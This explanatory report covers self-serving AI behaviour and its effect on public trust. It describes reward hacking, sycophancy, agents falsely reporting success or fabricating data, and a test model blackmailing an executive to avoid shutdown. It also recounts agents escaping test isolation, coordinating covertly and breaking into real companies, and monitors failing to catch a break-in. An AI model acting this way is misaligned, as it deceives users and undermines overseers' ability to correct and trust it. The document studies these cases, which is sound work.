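# Self-serving behaviour in deployed AI and public trust

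## What is self-serving behaviour in an AI system, and what is public trust?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is self-serving when it advances its own score, its continued operation or its operator's advantage at the expense of the people it should serve. The term describes who gains and who loses, and does not imply that the system is conscious or has intentions. Self-serving behaviour matters because hospitals, banks, carriers and public agencies now use AI systems on patients, customers, passengers and claimants, who can seldom check the work themselves.

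Any such system has a developer, which builds the AI model, and an operator, such as a hospital, bank or agency, which puts it to use. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A deployed system is one in real use by customers, staff or the public. Many are agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, sending forms or running software.

Researchers usually treat the subject as part of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers, users or the public want from it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a range of misalignment from ordinary errors, through strategic behaviour such as exploiting a loophole, to lasting malign goals. It places today's worst cases in the middle and finds no demonstration that deployed models have such goals. Self-serving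 behaviour doesn't fit the term neatly, though, because a system that steers customers towards expensive products may do exactly what its operator wants and be misaligned only with the customers.

The evidence comes from three kinds of settings, which deserve different weight. Some behaviour occurs in products people use. Some occurs during training or testing but reaches real systems. For example, in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Much of the behaviour occurs only in simulated tests with fictitious customers, companies and databases.

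### Who gains

One kind of self-serving behaviour raises the system's own score, the number that a developer or operator uses to train or grade it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents that run code and edit files, defines it as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process. Sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them, is also of this kind, because users' approval often forms part of the score.

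False reports of success do too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In one kind of failure, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that isn't recorded in the database. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Of these, 616 ended with a false claim of success, 753 ended with an honest admission, and the rest were ambiguous. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

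In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of runs, the agent never saw any part of at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the log of what the agent did, so they did not have to guess the agent's motive. They also cannot establish from this comparison that agents made false reports because they were rewarded for appearing to finish.

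A system may also act to keep itself running. CSIS describes a simulated company in which a model read fictional emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Shutdown interferes with almost any task, so a system that pursues its task hard enough has a reason to resist it, even without a survival instinct. Researchers call the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal "scheming". The cases CSIS collects come from staged tests, and self-preservation is the kind of self-serving behaviour with the least evidence from ordinary use.

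Self-serving behaviour can also benefit the operator or developer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared shopping assistants with and without an instruction to persuade. Assistants given the instruction used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and attached caveats to the unsponsored books far more often. Outright fabrication was rare, at 3 points. Without the instruction, the differences nearly vanished. Steering can also be much subtler. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) works through a synthetic case in which the assistant merely asks about the attribute where the sponsored product is strongest. The customer answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answer faithfully, but the customer may still end up with the worse product.

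The gain can even go to one person inside the operator. In a trial from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), projected operating income was $30,000 below the target for a chief executive's bonus. In its reasoning, the model noted the bonus and calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 that quarter. It then recommended ending the programme, citing execution risk, missing expertise and margins. The model treated the bonus as another business consideration, and the test does not establish that it recognised a conflict of interest and hid it.

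These categories overlap. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the measure of user engagement in commercial assistants is often also the training target. In those cases, an answer that keeps a user talking raises both the system's score and the developer's revenue.

### How an imperfect measure produces it

Developers cannot express "help this person well" as a number, so they pick a proxy, something countable that usually goes along with good help, such as approving clicks, passed tests or closed cases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. During training, the model repeatedly produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nothing in this process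 measures r\*. Early on, r\* and r̃ tend to rise together because better work also scores better. Under stronger optimisation pressure, the model starts producing outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, and training reinforces them as readily as the good ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In a hypothetical case, a public agency scores a benefits assistant on the number of cases it closes. The assistant closes 100 cases but leaves 20 of them unresolved, so it scores 100 while the public gets 80 resolved cases. The proxy gap is 80 − 100 = −20. Suppose a more careful version closes 90 cases and resolves all of them. The less careful version leaves the public with ten fewer resolved cases, but training reinforces its habits because it scores 100 rather than 90, and this doesn't require the assistant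 to want anything.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require that the proxy track the true goal under some baseline behaviour, and that optimising the proxy then lead to a worse true result than the baseline. Their traffic example uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but not once a system optimises speed alone. If the careful assistant is the baseline, a fall from 90 resolved cases to 80 is reward hacking, but if the baseline is 70, then 80 is an improvement, even though the score is misleading. Choosing a better proxy offers only limited protection, because Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that hardly any useful proxy can meet the strict conditions needed to rule out such divergence.

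The way training amplifies sycophancy can be described mathematically. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer, and train the assistant to earn that reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Agreement with a user's false belief rises exactly when agreeing answers have, on average, a larger multiplier than correcting ones. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and the reward is one point higher for agreement than for correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 54% at β = 1 and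 76% at β = 2. A modest preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency to agree, but there is little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with the false claim.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the combined changes weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway and began to reverse the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The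 diagnosis is the company's own early assessment, though it matches what the theory predicts.

Further reinforcement learning (training by reward) may also increase reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version that had gone through more of this training. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it covers only one model family.

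Reward does not explain all of a model's deference, some of which comes from imitating human writing. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. Models that had learned only from text, before any training on preferences, already leaned towards an answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and leaned further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that early stage and present in every later version, so this behaviour comes from later training by developers.

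### Error, bias and deliberate design

If a benefits assistant were merely unreliable, it would close some unresolved cases and leave some resolved ones open, so its errors would lower its score about as often as they raised it. Sycophancy can be tested directly by removing the user's opinion from the question. If the wrong answer remains, sycophancy did not cause it. Shapira and colleagues exclude failures that occur even when the user reveals no belief, because these reflect a lack of competence.

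Single cases are harder to judge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh to see everything, but the interface kept requesting 100. That could be an oversight. A bias shows only across many cases, and in the paper's data, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved.

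Bias in data works differently. If past caseworkers rejected claims from one district unusually often, an assistant that learned from their records will tend to do the same, even where a rejection earns it no points and makes nobody any money. An operator may also deliberately programme the system against the public, for instance by ordering it to close every claim after one unanswered letter, knowing that many claimants have moved house. Design researchers call such choices in consumer products *dark patterns*, a term *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses for deliberate choices that steer users towards outcomes that benefit the provider at the users' expense. Here the self-serving party is a person or a company, and the system carries out the plan. An instruction to persuade is a borderline case, because the operator sets the aim but the model works out how to achieve it.

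Biased data and a deliberate rule can look identical from outside, and a habit the system learned from how it was scored may look the same. A claimant sees a rejection letter, and a statistician sees a district with too many of them. Telling the causes apart requires the training data, the scoring rule and the operator's instructions, which the public normally lacks. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a company can give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's own.

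### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Public trust is people's willingness to depend on a system or institution they cannot check for themselves. The idea derives from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

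Reliance means depending on something, with or without trusting it. A claimant with no other way to get a payment will use the benefits assistant even if they believe nothing it produces, so usage figures are poor evidence of trust. A system or institution is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, whether or not people trust it. People may trust a sycophantic assistant that doesn't deserve it, or fail to trust a sound one. Predictability is also different from trust. Mayer and colleagues observe that people can predict how a manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news will react, and so they don't bring that manager bad news.

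They trace trust to the truster's general readiness to trust and to three perceived qualities of the other party. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives the party influence in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the truster believes the party wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, and it includes matching words with deeds.

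| Behaviour | Who gains | Ground it chiefly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system's score | Benevolence: the effort goes to the measure, not the person |
| Sycophancy | The system's score | Integrity: the answer sacrifices accuracy while seeming kind |
| False report of success | The system's score | Integrity: words and deeds disagree |
| Resisting shutdown | The system's continued operation | Integrity: the system breaks the principle that people may correct it |
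| Steering towards what pays | The operator or developer | Benevolence: profit shapes the advice |
| Random error | Nobody | Ability |

None of the self-serving behaviours is mainly a failure of ability. A more able system can commit all of them more effectively.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in people, and their definition covers a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition, which an AI system fits only loosely. Survey evidence suggests that the public makes fewer distinctions when judging machines. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which used an eleven-item scale of trust in AI, ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966 and were practically one judgement, while competence remained separate.

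That split matches an older distinction between competence failures, which are honest mistakes, and integrity violations, which are breaches of honesty or duty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain why people weigh them differently. Even competent people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence. But people generally believe that honest people do not steal even when they could, so they take a single theft as strong evidence of dishonesty. If the public reasons the same way about machines, which experiments would need to test, the 20 unresolved cases will reduce trust far more when people read them as cheating than when they read them as mistakes.

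### Whom the public trusts

Public trust in AI can mean trust in the system, its developer, its operator or the regulator. Claimants who learn about the 20 cases may stop believing the assistant. They may also blame the developer who trained it, or the agency that chose to count closures. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of an AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind an incident.

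The regulator matters because people often trust strangers on the strength of laws and rules, which Kim and colleagues call institution-based trust. Incident reports and independent audits let outsiders see what a claimant cannot. An incident report notifies an authority or an affected party that an AI system caused harm or acted outside its bounds. An independent audit is an examination of a system or company by people who do not answer to it. Spillover is a change in attitude to one AI system that carries over to other systems, to their makers or to the institutions using them, so an agency with a sound assistant may lose public trust because somebody else's assistant behaved badly.

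## How often has such behaviour been seen outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how often deployed AI systems serve themselves or their operators at users' expense. People have posted hundreds of plausible examples online, and in 2026 two developers and a government testing body disclosed serious cases that reached real companies and people. These cases began in tests that ran without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how systems behave with customers. The online examples come from ordinary use, but nobody has compared them with the number of times a system behaved well, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

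### Reports from users

The largest collection of cases from ordinary use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 in which people showed an AI system misbehaving. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting deceit or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts, which an AI model cut to 183,420 by discarding the clearly irrelevant ones, under instructions to keep anything doubtful. These are posts that passed a loose filter, not transcripts as the study's summary calls them, and fewer than one in 200 passed the next step.

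In that step, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot makes misalignment or concealment more likely than an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase.

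In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which had not called for this. In a more typical case, a coding agent repeatedly announced that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then produced fake data to make the fix appear to work. When asked about it, the agent wrote that it had done so "so you'd stop being angry". That explanation is also generated text and doesn't establish a motive, but the fake data is a false report of success regardless. In another case, the chatbot Grok spent months giving a user ticket numbers and waiting times from a nonexistent review system for edits to its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

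Most of the harm was small or recoverable, because agents mainly work on code and data that people can restore from backups. In one exception, an agent told to clear a cache erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misread instructions may explain the worst losses better than scheming does.

The 698 incidents are therefore not a count of self-serving behaviour. The study's "scheming-related" category includes disobedience without concealment, as well as incidents that benefited nobody, such as the erased drive. The count also misses a good deal of self-serving behaviour because users have no reason to post screenshots of it, such as when a shopping assistant steers them towards a sponsored book or a chatbot gives them flattery they enjoy.

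The clearest case in a mass-market product is an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update reached the public through OpenAI's ordinary release process, not through an experiment in which testers set the model an impossible task or removed its safeguards. Nobody knows how many people acted on the model's advice. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but a list of incidents would count the update once, the same as the ticket numbers that Grok invented for a single user.

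### What the fivefold rise measures

The monthly count on X is the product of the number of interactions with AI systems (N), the share in which a system misbehaves (p), and the share of those cases that somebody notices and posts in words the search can catch (q). The study observed only this product, which rose 4.9-fold. If q stayed the same, p rose about two and a half times if N doubled over the period, and did not rise if N grew fivefold.

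Use of agents certainly grew. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models better suited to agent work before the study period ended. The study has no figures for how much agents were used, so it cannot separate worse behaviour from more use.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues have a partial check on q. Posts that passed the loose filter rose only 1.7-fold, while the proportion of them that scored 5 or more rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. So a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the rise. A shift from chatbots to agents could still explain it, even if both misbehave equally often, because an agent that deletes a file leaves better evidence than a chatbot that gives a strange answer.

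X users who write about AI are also disproportionately software professionals, so their posts over-represent coding agents relative to systems in hospitals, schools and public offices. Many employees cannot share what they see at work. And people can report only what they notice. A customer who receives confirmation of a refund that no database records, as in Advani's simulated airline conversations, may blame the bank. The true number of cases is almost certainly higher than 698.

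Some of the 698 may be wrong, because people can doctor screenshots and an AI model did the scoring. To test the scoring, two human reviewers scored 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. That is respectable, but the study picked this model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Qualifying posts are also so rare that an error rate too low to show up in 52 posts could still distort the count. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 400 of the filtered posts, those errors would account for about 460 of the 895. Its instructions were to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which should reduce such mistakes.

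The individual cases that outsiders could confirm are still credible, such as the matplotlib one, which the volunteer documented himself. The study is good evidence that these behaviours occur in ordinary use, but it is a weak basis for estimating how fast they are spreading.

### Cases from testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

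OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were looking for answers to a test. They were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages and divide up the work, though some declined to join in. Most already had the correct answer, but they had inferred from public material about the test that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. This is reward hacking in which an attempt to satisfy a grader harmed real third parties.

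OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, and its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover this test. The agents obtained limited private data and a range of credentials, copied some private test data into a public dataset, and used accounts on four other services. No OpenAI customer data or products were affected. In a later experiment, the company found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs in the production ChatGPT set-up. This is encouraging, but it is a relative reduction measured on a hacking test and does not show how often customers encounter such behaviour.

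The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases across six runs. All were hacking exercises against fictional targets. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left access open. The models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used in released products.

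In the most harmful case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research system, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

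A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and the first search missed it because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), evaluations, training runs and logs of subordinate agents, so the search mainly checked the company's own work rather than customers' conversations. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

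The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in late July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The open internet connection and the removal of the developers' filters were both deliberate. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, largely because a software maintainer refused to accept malicious code despite pressure from one agent. Several other attempts nearly caused harm.

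Some of those runs contained a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Impossible tasks played a part at OpenAI too, where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. But some of the institute's agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

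### Anthropic's change of explanation

On July 30, Anthropic judged its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software around a model during a test. The prompts had said there was no internet access, so by Anthropic's account the models had some reason to think real companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped.

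By the end of August the company's view had shifted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security but added two failures in the models themselves: interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

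The new explanation rests largely on experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently when it was far into a task. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly supported this explanation.

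The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop now looks like luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. The July report had treated that decision as a hopeful sign about newer models.

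The change matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Closing an internet connection fixes an operational error, which poses little risk to customers who never use the test environment. A tendency to interpret evidence in favour of finishing the task belongs to the model and may also affect its other work. The new explanation makes the incidents look less like honest mistakes and more like integrity violations. The revision is also a reason to treat any early account of an incident with caution, particularly when it comes from the developer and relies on the model's own reasoning.

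Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions, and the company found that the filters on a released model would have blocked the three main incidents. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it's hard to know how worrying the 30% is. Anthropic found no single root cause, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate separately.

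### What incident lists leave out

Public databases of AI incidents are an unreliable guide to how often such behaviour occurs. They draw heavily on news reports, which favour vivid stories and measurable harm over cases such as an agent quietly inventing its results. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear. What counts as one incident also varies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers all 19 of the UK institute's actions in a single entry, while counting runs would give ten. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X.

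An entry can also repeat an explanation that its source has abandoned. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the Anthropic cases to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is dated September 1, the day after Anthropic publicly added the two alignment failures.

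Lists that depend on companies coming forward can miss incidents that companies don't disclose. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

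Eleven days later OpenAI published six further reports under a new disclosure framework. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), all six cases came from training or evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that OpenAI did not present the six as a measure of frequency, and that an incident can qualify under the framework even if it caused no harm. A rule this broad should produce more disclosures even if the models behave no worse than before.

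More cases emerged that autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports a false tip to police, and Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports the hacking of an Australian health data portal.

### Rates and their denominators

A few of the 2026 figures do come with a total, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. The results differ enormously.

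| Setting | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the UK AISI exercise | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the same exercise | 1 run with unsanctioned actions | 35 runs | 3% |
| Claude models in the first Anthropic review | 6 runs with break-ins | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| Posts on X, from Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 incidents | Unknown | None |

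The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and the definition of a case differed. The UK institute counted any action outside the bounds of the test, while Anthropic looked for break-ins. The first three rows show how much a rate depends on the conditions. One model engaged in misconduct in a fifth of its runs on a hard hacking task with an open connection and no filters, but few customers use a model in this way.

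The closest thing to an everyday rate comes from Anthropic's automated monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the company's findings, puts the rate at under 0.01% of completions for getting round a restriction and under 0.0002% for clear dishonesty. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. At the upper limit of 0.01%, with cases spread evenly, about 1% of tasks with 100 completions would include at least one circumvention. These figures include only the misconduct that the monitor recognised. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

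The evidence indicates that self-serving behaviour occurs in products people use, that reports of agents misbehaving rose sharply over the winter of 2025–26, and that the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's unintended targets came from testing. It is not enough to estimate how often customers encounter such behaviour, or to conclude that the average interaction has become less honest. A search of X provides almost no evidence for or against such behaviour in hospitals, banks and public offices.

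Developers have records that could help narrow this gap. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI already uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user became unhappy, and then to check whether the system did something misaligned. To publish a rate, developers would also need a random sample, because a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss sycophancy.

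## How does one system's misconduct change trust in it and in other AI?

In experiments, people who see an algorithm fail lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person who failed, and come to expect worse from other systems of the same kind. It is less clear whether self-serving conduct reduces trust more than an honest mistake that does the same damage. Research on betrayal suggests that it does, but mostly concerns people and safety products. The main experiments on AI involve either errors or sabotage and do not compare the two.

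### Confidence after an honest error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people a financial reason to pick the better forecaster. In the first of five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, based on their application data. A statistical model also predicted each student's performance. Some participants first saw the model's results on 15 applicants, some saw their own, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Each person then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for ten more applicants. They earned one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual performance.

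Betting on the model earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 in the control group. Seeing their own results did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in their own forecasts, even though their errors were larger than the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

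The result also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts doesn't explain it. It persisted on a task where humans made almost twice as much error as the model, though the effect was smaller. Most participants who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would bet on it.

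People do not start out hostile to algorithms. The control group in the first study had more confidence in the model than in themselves, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The two studies are compatible if people start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply once it errs.

The model in these experiments made forecasting errors, but nobody had reason to suspect it of misconduct. Its record showed how large the errors were. Deception does further damage because it makes the record less informative. In Advani's simulated conversations, an airline's agent announced a refund it never recorded. A customer who discovers this has reason to doubt the agent's earlier confirmations too, whereas a refund that was five dollars short would give no such reason.

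### Betrayal by something meant to protect

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags, a choice described in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015). The risk of dying in a serious accident was 2% with the first airbag and 1% with the second, but the second added a 0.01% risk that the airbag would deploy forcefully enough to kill someone who would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious accidents, the first car would lead to 200 deaths and the second to 101, one of them caused by the airbag.

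The second car is safer, but consumers tend to give up overall protection to avoid a very small chance that the safety product itself will harm them. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff examined this tendency in five further studies and found that it weakened when something dampened the emotional response, for example when people chose for somebody else or when the product harmed them by failing to act. If the same holds for AI, an agent that doesn't report a gap in its work may provoke less anger than one that invents a result, even if both mislead the user equally.

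In the original experiments, the sense of betrayal also depended on the betrayer's duty. Participants rated treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. By this logic, people should react more strongly to a benefits assistant that closes their case to raise its own score than to a shopping assistant that recommends a sponsored book, because claimants depend on the benefits assistant for help.

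Scholars disagree about whether such reactions are mistaken. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often make moral judgements by rules of thumb. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accepted that general claim in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, but defended people's reluctance to risk betrayal. But a buyer who chooses a less safe airbag to avoid betrayal is more likely to die. The trade-off may be different for an AI system, because a deceptive act can be evidence of how the system will behave next time, whereas the airbag's risk is already known.

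In experiments with money, people show a similar reluctance to trust other people. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) offered people in six countries a gamble whose result depended either on chance or on another person, with the same payoffs and odds. People were less willing to take the risk when the result depended on another person.

Individuals vary widely around the average. Aimone and colleagues asked 56 students for the lowest chance of a fair split at which they would give up a sure $10, once with a human partner and once with a lottery. On average, they required a 53.5% chance with the partner and 49.4% with the lottery. However, 25 students demanded better odds from the person, 18 demanded better odds from the lottery, and 13 treated the two alike. With so few students, a split of 25 to 18 could easily arise by chance, so this experiment is weak evidence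 that most people are averse to betrayal.

An AI system falls somewhere between a person and a lottery. The airbag experiment suggests that people can feel betrayed by an object with no intentions at all. But in work that Longoni, Cian and Kyung review, people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm. One explanation is that people look for a responsible human to be angry at. If so, self-serving behaviour by a system may damage trust in its developer or operator more than trust in the system itself.

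A direct test would hold the damage constant and change only the reason for it. All participants might read that a benefits assistant left 20 of 100 cases unresolved. The researchers would tell one group that a software fault was responsible, another that the assistant had learned to close cases for a higher score, and a third that the agency had ordered the closures. They would then ask participants whether they would rely on the assistant again and whom they blamed. Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor the spillover researchers made this comparison, so their results cannot show how much further a self-serving motive reduces trust.

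### From one assistant to all AI

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments on whether one assistant's wrongdoing changes people's opinions of other assistants. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant at a company facing an important deadline. Some read that the assistant was a chatbot and others that it was human. In the immoral version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to cause damage it could blame for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffered and many of them were scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software by the standard procedure and work continued as usual.

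Participants then rated the assistant, and chatbot or human assistants in general, from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to act immorally, how likely they were to act morally, and how much moral concern they deserved. In the immoral version, participants imagined an assistant that served itself at its colleagues' expense, which is a closer match to self-serving behaviour than a forecasting error is.

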